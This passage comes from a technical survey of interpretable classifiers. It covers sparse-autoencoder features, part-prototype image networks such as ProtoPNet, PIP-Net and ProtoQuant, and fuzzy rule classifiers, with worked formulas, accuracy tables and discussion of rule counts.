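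It is less clear whether these features improve accuracy. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports macro-F1 scores above 0.8 and that the features outperformed word counts and the language model's raw internal numbers. Dugan and colleagues cite other studies in which the features only matched the raw numbers. The stronger reason to use the features is probably that people can read them.

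People can also use the features to study an existing classifier without replacing any part of it. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for doing this. For a news classifier, it can show snippets that activate a feature for sports statistics, along with the classifier's errors on those articles. Users can quickly check whether the feature's description is too broad by typing in their own text and seeing whether it activates the feature.

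### Named features in fuzzy fingerprints

Nobody appears to have built fuzzy fingerprints from concepts or sparse-autoencoder features. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers in their embeddings have no explicit meaning, but for future work they plan to try other classifiers and tasks. Ribeiro and colleagues also rank unnamed units.

The combination seems feasible. A fingerprint could list features such as "the word *thorough*" instead of unit numbers. Feature activations usually can't be negative, so developers wouldn't have to choose between signed and absolute values.

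However, ranking by total activation could put the same common features at the top of every list. The weighting that Rosa and colleagues used for tweets, log(N/n), might not help. The feature for "thorough" occurs in 9,606 human reviews and 79,708 AI-written ones. There are two classes (N = 2) and the feature occurs in both (n = 2), so its weight would be log(1), or 0, even though it is a strong sign of AI writing. A developer would need a weighting based on how often a feature occurs in each class, not just whether it occurs.

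Only a few features are active at a time, so short lists of features might rarely overlap, just like short lists of units. Dugan and colleagues avoid both problems by training a weight for each feature, but adding a new class would then require retraining the classifier.

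## How do image classifiers match parts to prototypes?

Part-prototype classifiers divide an image into a grid of patches, compare every patch with stored typical parts, and add up the best matches for each class. The better recent versions are usually 0 to 3 points less accurate than an ordinary network with the same encoder, including on ImageNet. Many published comparisons are hard to interpret because changing the encoder, cropping the images or combining several models can each shift accuracy by about 5 points.

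### How ProtoPNet scores an image

Most later part-prototype models build on ProtoPNet. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018; final version 2019) tested it mainly on CUB, a set of almost 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species.

ProtoPNet's encoder is a convolutional network, a kind of image network whose output keeps the layout of the image. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the output is a grid of 7 × 7 patch embeddings. Each species has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 in total, and a prototype is a list of numbers as long as a patch embedding. For each prototype p, ProtoPNet does the following:

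1. It computes the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖² to each of the 49 patch embeddings z.
2. It turns each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. It keeps the highest of the 49 similarities and ignores the rest.

The score of a class is then a weighted sum of these highest similarities, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

With ε = 0.0001, an exact match gives a similarity of 9.21. The similarity falls to log(1.1/0.1001) = 2.40 at a squared distance of 0.1, log(2/1.0001) = 0.69 at 1, and 0.10 at 10. One very close match can therefore outweigh several moderate ones.

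Suppose the closest matches in a photograph are at squared distances of 0.1 and 1 from the sparrow's head and wing prototypes, and 1 and 10 from the wren's. If each prototype counts fully for its own class and not at all for the other, the sparrow scores 2.40 + 0.69 = 3.09 and the wren scores 0.69 + 0.10 = 0.79.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker matches a stored head with a similarity of 6.50, and its wing matches a stored wing with a similarity of 4.39. A user can see both stored parts, where they matched in the new photograph and how many points each one added. The classifier adds up these points much as a fuzzy fingerprint classifier does, but it shows a picture for each term instead of a unit number.

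### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together, while the weights in the final sum stay fixed at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. It minimizes the classification error plus λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep, where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two extra terms count:

Clst = (1/n) Σ_i min_(p in own class) min_z ‖z − p‖²

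Sep = −(1/n) Σ_i min_(p in other classes) min_z ‖z − p‖²

The sums run over the n training images, and z runs over the patches of image i. The cluster cost, Clst, is low when every image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own class. The separation cost, Sep, is low when every patch is far from the prototypes of other classes. Suppose the smallest squared distance from any patch of an image to a prototype is 0.1 for prototypes of its own class and 1 for those of other classes. The image then adds 0.1 to the first sum and −1 to the second.

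The separation cost and the negative weights both steer prototypes towards distinctive parts. If a sparrow prototype represented a part all birds have, such as an eye, wrens would match it too, and training would penalize that.

The second stage is projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from a training image of the same class. The third stage retrains only the weights, with a penalty that pushes the weights for other classes' prototypes towards 0. The penalty reduces reasoning of the form "it's a sparrow because it doesn't have a wren's wing".

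In the third stage, the penalty doesn't apply to the weights of a class's own prototypes, and Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* that some of these weights become negative. If this happens to the weight of a sparrow's wing prototype, a close match with it counts against the sparrow class. A user can see this by looking at the weights, but is unlikely to expect it.

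### Why projection matters

Without projection, even the training patch nearest to a prototype could represent it poorly, like the earlier sentence about lovely staff. After projection, the similarity score measures how closely the new image matches a patch from a known photograph.

Projection could also change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that it can't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only slightly and the top two scores are far enough apart. The required gap is 2m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. For ten prototypes per class, the gap is between about 14 and 16 points for any δ. The theorem therefore covers only fairly confident predictions, and developers have to test whether projection changes the others.

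ProtoPNet shows users a prototype by enlarging the 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the source photograph and drawing a rectangle around the top 5% of values. This can mislead users, because a patch embedding may depend on pixels far outside the rectangle.

### Trees, shared parts and abstaining

Most later models keep the encoder, the grid and the best-match step, as *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes. They differ in how many prototypes they store and how they use the similarities.

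*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) introduces ProtoTree, which replaces the sum with a decision tree. Each branching point holds one prototype and sends the image down one of two branches, depending on whether any patch matches it. A user can follow a path such as "no red throat, striped wing, short beak" down to a species. ProtoTree needs only about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet, partly because a single test can separate whole groups of species. But if the classifier follows only one path, taking the wrong branch near the top rules out the correct species, whereas in a sum the other parts can make up for one bad match.

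ProtoPool keeps the sum but lets classes share prototypes, so several species with black wings don't each need their own black-wing prototype. Each class has a few slots, and training fills each one with a prototype from a common pool. Neural networks can't learn an all-or-nothing choice directly, so ProtoPool uses the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which one of its developers explains in a set of slides (Zielinski, 2023). Each slot starts with a mixture of prototypes that gradually narrows to one.

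ProtoPool also subtracts a prototype's average similarity over the grid of patches from its highest similarity. A prototype of plain sky with a similarity of 5 to every patch gets 0, while a beak prototype with a similarity of 5 to one patch and 0.5 on average gets 4.5. This favours small, distinct parts over background.

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) is designed to keep each prototype from standing for different things in different images. The classifier first learns prototypes without class labels, by training to assign the same prototype to the same patch in two altered versions of an image. At each patch, a softmax divides a total of 1 among all the prototypes. PIP-Net then takes each prototype's highest value across the image and multiplies it by class weights, which are never negative and mostly zero.

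In PIP-Net, a match can only add to a class's score. If no part of the image clearly matches a prototype, every class scores close to 0, and PIP-Net can leave the image unclassified. For example, with 768 prototypes, a patch that resembles all of them equally gives each one a score of about 0.001. The AIX Group, the research group of two of PIP-Net's developers, emphasizes this advantage. ProtoPNet has no built-in way to leave an image unclassified, because its final softmax turns even very weak scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

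PIP-Net, however, does not use projection. The patches it shows for a prototype are examples that match it well, but the prototype need not equal any of them.

### Prototypes that change shape

A folded wing and a spread wing cover different patches of an image, so a prototype made of a single patch may miss one of them. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with ProtoViT, which uses a vision transformer as its encoder. The transformer splits the image into small square patches and computes an embedding for each, plus one for the whole image. ProtoViT subtracts the whole-image embedding from each patch embedding, which leaves what is particular to that patch.

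Each ProtoViT prototype has up to four pieces, and each piece has to match a different square of the image. The classifier first pairs the piece and square with the highest cosine similarity, then looks for the next pair among the squares around the last one, including diagonally. Once every piece has a square, it adds up the similarities. During training, it drops pieces that don't resemble the rest of their prototype, and it scales up the sum to compensate. If two of four pieces remain, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, the score is (0.9 + 0.7) × 4/2 = 3.2.

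ProtoViT always takes the best remaining pair, which is easy to follow but can miss the best overall match. Suppose one piece has a similarity of 0.9 to square A and 0.8 to its neighbour B, and a second piece has 0.85 to A and 0.3 to B. ProtoViT matches the first piece to A and the second to B, for a total of 1.2, while the opposite pairing would total 1.65.

ProtoViT projects its prototypes onto real image patches, as ProtoPNet does. ProtoPFormer, an earlier transformer version, skips projection because it lowered accuracy. Ma and colleagues suspect that this happened because ProtoPFormer's prototypes were too far from any real patch. If so, pictures of the nearest patches wouldn't explain its decisions well.

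### What the prototype layer costs

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that used the same encoders and cropped photographs. Across six encoders, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 2.9 points higher with VGG19 to 3.5 points lower with ResNet-152. *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025), which combines photographs with genetic data, includes a similar test on photographs alone. ProtoPNet's balanced accuracy was 2.3 points higher with VGG-16 and 0.7 points higher with ResNet-50, but 3.5 points lower with DenseNet-161.

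In these nine comparisons, prototypes improved the result for all four encoders whose ordinary version scored below 80% and worsened it for all five that scored above. ProtoPNet's extra layers and training may help a weak encoder more than a strong one. Some of the pattern could also be chance, since an ordinary network that happened to train badly would score low and make the prototype version look better by comparison.

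Other choices often affect accuracy more than the prototype layer does. The table shows three examples on the bird photographs. The cropping result comes from Chen and colleagues, the result for combined models from Huang and colleagues, and the encoder result from *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which lists accuracies separately for each encoder.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
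|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping each photograph to the bird | ProtoPNet with DenseNet-161 | 75.7% | 80.1% |
| Replacing ResNet-34 with a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist | ProtoPool | 80.3% | 85.5% |
| Combining five models instead of using one | ProtoTree | 82.2% | 87.2% |

iNaturalist is a large collection of photographs of plants and animals, so an encoder pretrained on it has a head start with birds. This probably explains why *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* reports that ProtoTree is more accurate than ProtoPNet. ProtoTree's 82.2% in the table comes from the iNaturalist encoder. When Huang and colleagues compared both models on five encoders pretrained on ImageNet, ProtoPNet was ahead by 7 to 9 points, and ProtoTree trailed the ordinary networks by 6 to 12. ProtoPool did much better in the same comparison, with results between 2.0 points below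 the ordinary network and 3.3 above it.

Combining models causes a similar problem. Chen and colleagues added the scores of three ProtoPNets and reached 84.8% accuracy on cropped bird images, which they describe as on par with some of the best deep networks. But developers can combine ordinary networks too, and a user of the combined ProtoPNet has 30 prototypes per species to look at instead of ten.

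Comparison with old baselines also makes some later models look better. Huang and colleagues' improved version of ProtoPNet beats an ordinary VGG19 by 7.4 points, 82.5% to 75.1%. However, all five of their scores for ordinary networks are identical to those in the ProtoPNet paper. Training methods improved in the years between, so some of the gain may come from better training rather than from prototypes.

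### Results from 2026

Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) test *ProtoQuant* more broadly, on birds, cars, dogs, flowers and ImageNet. ProtoQuant freezes the encoder of a trained image classifier and builds a codebook, a shared list of part-prototypes with about ten times as many prototypes as classes. Training assigns each patch embedding to the prototype closest in direction and moves that prototype towards the embedding. This step needs no class labels. A new final layer, modelled on PIP-Net's, then learns non-negative weights from the prototypes to the classes.

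Janusz and colleagues describe the prototypes as grounded in the training data. This grounding is weaker than in ProtoPNet, because each prototype ends up near the average of many patches and may not equal any real patch.

Their matching formula also seems to contain a mistake. It multiplies each cosine similarity by 0.1 before the softmax, so the best possible match would count only 1.22 times as much as the worst. They write that smaller values of this factor sharpen the competition among prototypes, which would be true if the formula divided by it instead.

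The table lists the ordinary network's accuracy, then ProtoQuant's. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, and DeiT and ViT are vision transformers.

| Encoder | Birds | Cars | Dogs | Flowers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.5 → 82.5 | 89.0 → 88.2 | 89.0 → 88.0 | 92.8 → 95.4 | 80.9 → 77.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4 → 87.6 | 92.4 → 92.6 | 92.0 → 91.2 | 97.1 → 97.0 | – |
| DeiT-Small | 86.9 → 86.9 | 89.9 → 91.0 | 89.8 → 89.8 | 96.4 → 95.0 | – |
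| ConvNeXt-Large | – | – | – | – | 84.1 → 82.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | – | – | – | – | 80.7 → 80.1 |

ProtoQuant was less accurate than an ordinary network in ten of the fifteen comparisons, but never by more than 3 points. PIP-Net lost more accuracy in the same study. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, it scored about 4 points below the ordinary network on birds and cars, 5 below on flowers and 11 below on dogs.

With ViT-B/16, ProtoQuant scores about 0.9 points lower than the ordinary network. About 0.4 points of that loss come from using patches and the rest from the prototypes. The ordinary network scores 81.07% when it uses the whole-image embedding and 80.70% when it averages the patches instead. ProtoQuant, which has to work with patches, scores 80.13%.

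ProtoViT scored 85.4% on birds with DeiT-Small, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary DeiT-Small in the ProtoPFormer paper. Janusz and colleagues report 86.9% for the ordinary network, which would put ProtoViT 1.5 points behind. However, they cite a later version of DeiT, so better pretraining could account for the difference.

ProtoQuant loses accuracy when it can use fewer prototypes. With ConvNeXt-Tiny on birds, it scored 87.8% with all 3,000 prototypes but 67.2% when each species could use only its ten most important ones. Further training raised the restricted version, which is much easier to read, to 86.1%.

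Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) compared several prototype methods in *DisParQ* using DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on unlabelled images. For PIP-Net and ProtoQuant, they trained an ordinary output layer on the prototype scores instead of using each method's own non-negative weights. The results for these two therefore show how much useful information the scores retain, and either method might do worse with its own weights.

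| Input to the output layer | Birds | Cars | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 embedding, no prototypes | 90.4% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 99.7% |
| PIP-Net | 88.9% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 99.6% |
| ProtoQuant | 84.9% | 91.3% | 86.0% | 99.6% |
| DisParQ | 89.4% | 91.0% | 87.8% | 99.7% |

PIP-Net does much better here than in the ProtoQuant paper, losing less than 2 points of accuracy. ProtoQuant does worse, losing 5.5 points on birds. Three researchers worked on both papers, so they had no obvious reason to treat ProtoQuant unfairly. ProtoQuant may do worse because it is designed to start from a classifier that has already learned to separate classes, and DINOv2 had not.

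DisParQ, the study's new method, comes closest overall to the plain encoder, scoring 83.2% on ImageNet compared with 83.4% for DINOv2. It assigns every location in the image to one of at most 16 parts, chosen from a list of 1,024. For each part, it also records an attribute, a code for what that part looks like in this image, such as the type of wheel.

DisParQ classifies the description as a whole instead of adding up points for parts. A small transformer turns the description into a new embedding, and an ordinary output layer classifies that. A person can see which parts the classifier used, and can remove one to see how the prediction changes, but can't recompute the decision by hand as they can with ProtoPNet. Removing the attributes lowers accuracy by 12.2 points, so knowing which parts an image contains, and where, is not enough for this level of accuracy.

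### Why the survey is less favourable

Elhadri and colleagues conclude from their survey that part-prototype models are still not competitive with black-box models in accuracy. They collected problems reported in papers from 2019 to 2025, which offer plausible reasons for an accuracy gap, but they didn't run a new comparison, so the survey can't show how large the gap is.

Prototype-based image classifiers can't count parts or take account of how they relate to each other. ProtoPNet, for example, keeps only the best match for each prototype, so a photograph with one wheel can get the same wheel score as a photograph with four. The score would also stay the same if the wheel were on the roof, provided its patch embedding didn't change. An ordinary network can use the number and arrangement of parts.

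These classifiers are also often slower and less stable to train than ordinary ones, because training involves several stages and many settings. Elhadri and colleagues also report that accuracy falls when images are noisy or altered, which doesn't show up in tests on clean photographs of birds and cars.

Those tests probably also favour part-prototypes because a single part is often enough to tell two similar species or car models apart. Of the 53 papers in the survey, 42 concern images, and the models have had little testing beyond this kind of task.

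The ProtoQuant and DisParQ results appeared after Elhadri and colleagues had collected their papers. These results weaken the survey's conclusion, at least for ImageNet, but don't refute it. With ResNet-50, ProtoQuant loses 3 points of accuracy on ImageNet, so it makes about 16% more errors than the ordinary network. With ViT-B/16, it makes about 3% more errors than the ordinary network and 5% more than the version that uses the whole-image embedding.

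## How do fuzzy rules classify, and how many are needed?

A fuzzy rule classifier uses rules such as "if income is high and debt is low, the borrower will repay" and picks a class according to how well the rules fit the input. In a recent test on tables of data with up to 64 features, classifiers with about six rules averaged 78% accuracy and those with about 140 averaged 83%, compared with 87% for the best opaque method. Embeddings have too many numbers for the same approach, so researchers have instead written rules about properties such as an input's similarity to prototypes.

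### From numbers to a class

The classifier needs a fuzzy set for each term, such as "low", "medium" or "high". The simplest sets are triangular. For a feature that runs from 0 to 1, they could be

low(x) = max(0, 1 − 2x)

medium(x) = max(0, 1 − 2|x − 0.5|)

high(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

A value of 0.8 is then high to degree 0.6, medium to degree 0.4 and not low at all.

Suppose a lender has two rules. One predicts repayment if income is high and debt is low, and has a weight of 0.5. The other predicts default if income is medium and debt is medium, and has a weight of 0.9. A rule's weight sets how much the rule counts, and might reflect how often it was right in training. An applicant has an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

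| Prediction | Income | Debt | Minimum × weight | Product × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repays | high, 0.6 | low, 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18 |
| Defaults | medium, 0.4 | medium, 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.16 × 0.9 = 0.14 |

A rule's activation is the number calculated from its conditions, before weighting. If the lender uses the smaller membership value as the activation, the classifier predicts that the applicant will default. If the lender multiplies the two values, the classifier predicts that the applicant will repay. Multiplying lowers the activation of partial matches more than taking the minimum does, especially in rules with many conditions. If ten conditions each hold to degree 0.8, their minimum is 0.8 but their product is about 0.11.

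When a class has several rules, the classifier can follow the strongest rule or add up the rules for each class. The two methods can choose different classes. If one rule contributes 0.30 to class A and three rules contribute 0.15 each to class B, the strongest rule gives A, but the sum gives B, with 0.45. Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, prefer the strongest rule because users then need to read only one rule per decision.

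*A Study on Multi-Class Online Fuzzy Classifiers for Dynamic Environments* (Ajimoto, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) classifies an input by adding up the contributions of its rules. In its example, four rules cover every combination of "small" and "large" for two features. Positive weights favour class 1 and negative weights favour class 2. For one input, the rules contribute 0.384, −0.064, −0.048 and −0.056. The total is 0.216, so the classifier assigns the input to class 1, although three of the four rules favour class 2.

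### Why a full grid of rules fails

The most obvious way to get rules is to write one for every combination of terms, as in that example. With m terms for each of n features, this takes mⁿ rules. Three terms per feature therefore require 9 rules for two features, 59,049 for ten, and about 10³⁶⁶ for an embedding of 768 numbers.

Even 59,049 rules would be hard to learn. With 1,000 training examples, at least 98% of the rules would not be the best match for any example, so there would be little evidence about which class they should predict. The rules also overlap, because most values belong to two of the triangular terms. A single input could activate up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules.

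Having fewer rules doesn't help much if each one still has a condition on every feature. *Curse of Dimensionality for TSK Fuzzy Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with three rules that multiply their membership values. With few features, the rules might have 40%, 27% and 33% of the influence on a prediction, but with many features, one rule might have practically all of it and the next only two billionths. A user would then need to read only one rule, but it would have hundreds of conditions.

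### Ways to get by with fewer rules

Ajimoto and colleagues limit each rule to at most two features. With n features and m terms per feature, this takes m²·n(n−1)/2 + m·n + 1 rules. With three terms, that is 436 rules for ten features, but still about 2.65 million for 768 features. On seven small datasets, their classifier was about as accurate as a linear classifier trained in the same way. For the iris species versicolor, the rule with the highest weight was "if petal length is medium and petal width is medium", which is easy to check against the flowers. However, no single rule can describe a pattern that depends on three features together.

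Selecting features shrinks the grid more, since three features need only 27 rules, but it loses the information in the discarded features. This would probably work badly on embeddings, which seem to spread information over many numbers. Fuzzy fingerprints, for example, needed 300 of 768 units for their best score on DailyDialog. *An Adaptive Neuro-Fuzzy System with Integrated Feature Selection and Rule Extraction* (2022) also describes a rule base that grows only in proportion to the number of features. With three terms and 768 features, it would still contain 4,611 rules.

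Evolutionary search applies a genetic algorithm to whole sets of rules. In 1997, Ishibuchi, Murata and Türkşen gave such a search two goals, high accuracy and few rules, according to the review *Heuristic design of fuzzy inference systems* (2019). The search is slow and can miss good solutions. Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez tested it on about 40 datasets in *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (2025). With three conditions per rule and three terms per feature, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 62.1% when the limit on rules per class rose from five to thirty. More rules should make a classifier more flexible, so the search presumably failed to find good ones.

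Decision trees offer a faster way to find rules. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) adds one condition at a time, choosing the one that leaves the classes least mixed. It measures the mixture by the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ q_c², where q_c is class c's share of the examples that fit the rule, with each example weighted by how well it fits. If two examples of class A fit to degrees 0.9 and 0.8 and one example of class B fits to degree 0.3, the shares are 0.85 and 0.15 and the impurity is 0.255.

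This was more than 100 times faster than evolutionary search on large datasets. But because the tree keeps every condition it adds, it can miss two features that are useful only together. Across ten datasets, it averaged 76.9% accuracy with about ten rules, compared with 81.8% for CART, a standard decision tree. Adjusting where "low", "medium" and "high" begin and end raised the average to 79.7%, but nearly all of the gain came from one artificial dataset, where accuracy rose from 59.9% to 83.7%.

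Training methods from neural networks can also adjust the terms, as in the older system ANFIS, but the adjusted sets may overlap so much that "low" and "medium" lose their meaning. The gradient-descent study avoids this by keeping the terms fixed and learning only which conditions to use. Its rules for predicting diabetes include "if glucose level is high" for patients with the disease and "if body mass index is low" for those without it.

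Even these terms can mislead, because "high" is relative to the training data. A glucose level at or above the 60th percentile counts as fully high, even if a doctor would not call it high. The printed formula excludes values above the 80th percentile from "high", which is presumably a mistake.

Finally, a developer can write rules about prototypes instead of features. *Fair-by-design explainable models for prediction of recidivism* (2019) uses rules of the form "if x is similar to p₁ or … or p_P, then class c". The number of conditions depends on the number of prototypes, not features, so the rules can work with embeddings. However, as with the sentence and image prototypes described earlier, a user can't tell which features made an input similar to a prototype. The number of rules can also be large. *An Interpretable Deep Semantic Segmentation Method for Earth Observation* (2022), which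 labels satellite images, uses 500 prototypes, and therefore 500 rules, per class.

### Accuracy and rule counts on tabular data

*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) compared a new fuzzy tree, FERL, with many other classifiers on 30 datasets. The table shows average accuracy and size (the number of rules or, for trees, end points).

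| Classifier | Type | Accuracy | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERL, compact | Fuzzy rules | 77.8% | 6 |
| FERL, medium | Fuzzy rules | 79.2% | 43 |
| FERL, deep | Fuzzy rules | 83.2% | 143 |
| FURIA | Fuzzy rules | 78.5% | 69 |
| Fuzzy-UCS | Fuzzy rules | 78.6% | 1,483 |
| CART | Decision tree | 79.8% | 175 |
| FIGS | Sum of small trees | 80.6% | 28 |
| Logistic regression | Linear | 81.1% | – |
| Evidential deep learning | Neural network | 84.7% | – |
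| Gradient boosting | Many trees combined | 85.6% | – |
| Random forest | Many trees combined | 86.6% | – |

Six rules do surprisingly well here, scoring only 2 points below a decision tree almost thirty times as large, but they make about two thirds more errors than a random forest. The 143-rule version comes within 1.5 points of the neural network.

Only the compact version uses fixed terms such as "low" and "high". The larger versions learn cut-off points by finding the best cut-off in many random resamples of the data and taking the median. They make the boundary more gradual if the cut-offs vary a lot. Their conditions are therefore closer to "age below roughly 46" than to "age is low".

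It isn't clear that fuzziness itself helps. FIGS, which uses ordinary yes-or-no conditions, was smaller and more accurate than the medium version of FERL. Logistic regression, which isn't fuzzy either, had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of the 143 rules.

The gradient-descent study found a similar gap in accuracy, with 76.9% for about 14 fuzzy rules, 82.8% for a neural network and 85.9% for a random forest. When the classifier added up its rules instead of following the strongest one, it reached 78.0% with 50 rules. The main results table lists 32 rules for that accuracy, but in the detailed results the 32-rule version scored 77.4%.

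In an appendix, Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues report that a neural network still scored 83.3% when it received only the membership values for "low", "medium" and "high". These fixed terms therefore seem to preserve most of the useful information, although the researchers suspected that they were limiting the rules' accuracy. The rules probably lose accuracy because they are few and short, so they can't combine that information as flexibly as a network can.

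FERL's main advantage over an ordinary tree may be that it can show when a classification is uncertain. A rule with an activation of 0.7 assigns 0.7 of its support to classes and 0.3 to "unknown". FERL combines the support from its rules and returns every class whose support is within the unknown amount of the highest. With 0.45 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.20 unknown, it returns A and B, because B is only 0.15 below A, which is less than the 0.20 unknown. The deep version returned a single class for 74% of inputs, and its answers included the correct class 92% of the time.

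### Why a short list can be hard to follow

A small number of fuzzy rules can describe a complicated decision boundary. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues measured this by translating fuzzy rules into ordinary ones that make exactly the same decisions. One of their examples has three rules:

- If x₁ is low, then class 0.
- If x₂ is high, then class 1.
- If x₁ is high, then class 2.

In part of the space only one fuzzy rule applies. Elsewhere two apply, and the class comes from the one whose condition holds to a greater degree. Translating these rules into ordinary ones takes a separate rule for each fuzzy rule that could determine the class in each region, six in total. In the worst case, N fuzzy rules become N·2^(N−1) ordinary ones, so six fuzzy rules would become 192.

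On the *magic* dataset, six fuzzy rules became 143 ordinary rules, which matched the 81% accuracy of a decision tree with 1,336 leaves. On the *vehicle* dataset, eight fuzzy rules became 686 ordinary rules with only 44% accuracy, while a tree with 94 leaves reached 68%.

These rule counts probably exaggerate how hard it is to check one decision, since a user only has to compare the rules that apply to that input. They are a better measure of how hard it is to predict what the classifier will do with new inputs.

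### Rules about text embeddings

*Interpreting Contrastive Embeddings in Specific Domains with Fuzzy Rules* (Fumanal-Idocin, Jamalifard and Andreu-Perez, 2026; first presented in 2024) applies fuzzy rules to CLIP, a model that turns texts and images into embeddings of 512 numbers. The rules use four scores for a text's sentiment, such as how positive or subjective it is, instead of those numbers, and predict which cluster of embeddings the text belongs to.

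The conditions are therefore readable, but the rules assign texts to three or four clusters that an algorithm found rather than to categories a person chose. They describe how CLIP arranges texts and can't replace an output layer for a task such as telling good reviews from bad ones.

The team allowed at most 15 rules with three conditions each and used evolutionary search to find them. On 51 comments by stroke patients about their rehabilitation, four to six rules predicted the right cluster 64% to 70% of the time on average. The team mentions no separate test data, so the accuracy on new comments could be lower. Two of the three rule sets that the team printed for these comments had no rule for one of the four clusters, so the classifier could never choose that cluster.

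The fuzzy rules classified only 36% of 50,000 film reviews correctly. Gradient boosting reached 40% with the same four scores, so the rules were not the main problem. CLIP's arrangement of the reviews apparently has little to do with sentiment. Accuracy rose to between 44% and 47% on the 1,000 reviews closest to one picked at random.

### Rules about images of the gut

Vasilakakis and Iakovidis built a classifier that uses fuzzy rules about prototypes to detect disease in images of the digestive tract. A frozen vision transformer divides each image into 196 patches and turns each patch into 384 numbers. The classifier clusters each class's training patches and uses the cluster averages as prototypes. It then rates a new patch's similarity to each prototype as low, medium or high. If it classifies at least half of an image's patches as abnormal, it labels the image abnormal.

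The table compares this with an output layer and a support vector machine trained on the same embeddings. AUC is the probability that a random abnormal image gets a higher score than a random normal one. Dice measures how well the predicted area of a polyp overlaps the true area. Both have a maximum of 1.

| Dataset | Measure | Encoder trained on | Fuzzy rules | Output layer | Support vector machine |
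|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KID (capsule camera) | AUC | Gut images | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| KID (capsule camera) | AUC | ImageNet | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Kvasir-v2 (endoscopy) | AUC | Gut images | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Kvasir-v2 (endoscopy) | AUC | ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Kvasir-SEG (polyps) | Dice | Gut images | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Kvasir-SEG (polyps) | Dice | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

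The fuzzy classifier loses at most 0.03 with an encoder trained on gut images, but up to 0.08 with one trained on everyday photographs. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis didn't compare it with a fine-tuned network, which might do better than all three.

For KID, the classifier produced 35 rules, none with more than six conditions. Using 15 prototypes per class instead of five raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.85 without making the rules longer. An AUC of 0.85 would be higher than the output layer's, but the main results list 0.80 for what appears to be the same set-up, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

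The rules are short because each lists only the strongest conditions, while the decision adds up evidence from every prototype. The evidence from one prototype is the patch's similarity to it multiplied by that similarity's degree of membership in the best-fitting term. Suppose the terms peak at similarities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A patch with a similarity of 0.5 is fully "medium" and contributes 0.5, while one with a similarity of 0.66 is "high" to degree 0.53 and contributes 0.35. So a patch that looks more like diseased tissue can count as weaker evidence of disease, which a condition such as "similarity is high" doesn't show.

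The rules' conditions refer to prototypes, and the user sees the real patch of tissue closest to each one. The conditions don't use medical terms, so the user has to work out what each patch shows. In the two classification tasks, training treated every patch of an abnormal image as abnormal, so some "abnormal" prototypes may show healthy tissue. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis acknowledge this problem and plan to test the rules with clinicians.

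### Rules about named features of images

Rules can also use features that people have named. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained a neural network to detect such features in images, then gave its estimates to FERL. The rules and logistic regression scored 94.9% and 95.8%, respectively, on animal photographs, and 65.2% and 70.7% on photographs of 200 bird species. Ordinary image networks reached 84% to 88% on the same bird dataset in the ProtoQuant study, although the encoders may not be comparable.

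Logistic regression was more accurate on the birds mainly because it used more attributes for each decision. When the researchers limited it to as many attributes as the rules used, its accuracy fell to 58.1%.

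## How much must a person read as the model grows?

A person checking one decision of a part-prototype classifier may have to read about five prototypes or more than a thousand, depending on the design and on which prototypes are counted. Auditing the whole model usually takes longer. A design with ten prototypes per class has 2,000 prototypes for 200 bird species and would have 10,000 for 1,000 classes. Sharing prototypes between classes reduces the total, but a prototype shared by many classes is often harder to describe.

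### Three measures of size

Nauta and colleagues measured the size of PIP-Net in three ways. The global size is the number of prototypes with a non-zero weight for at least one class. The local size is the number of prototypes active for one input. Sparsity is the share of weights in the final layer that are zero.

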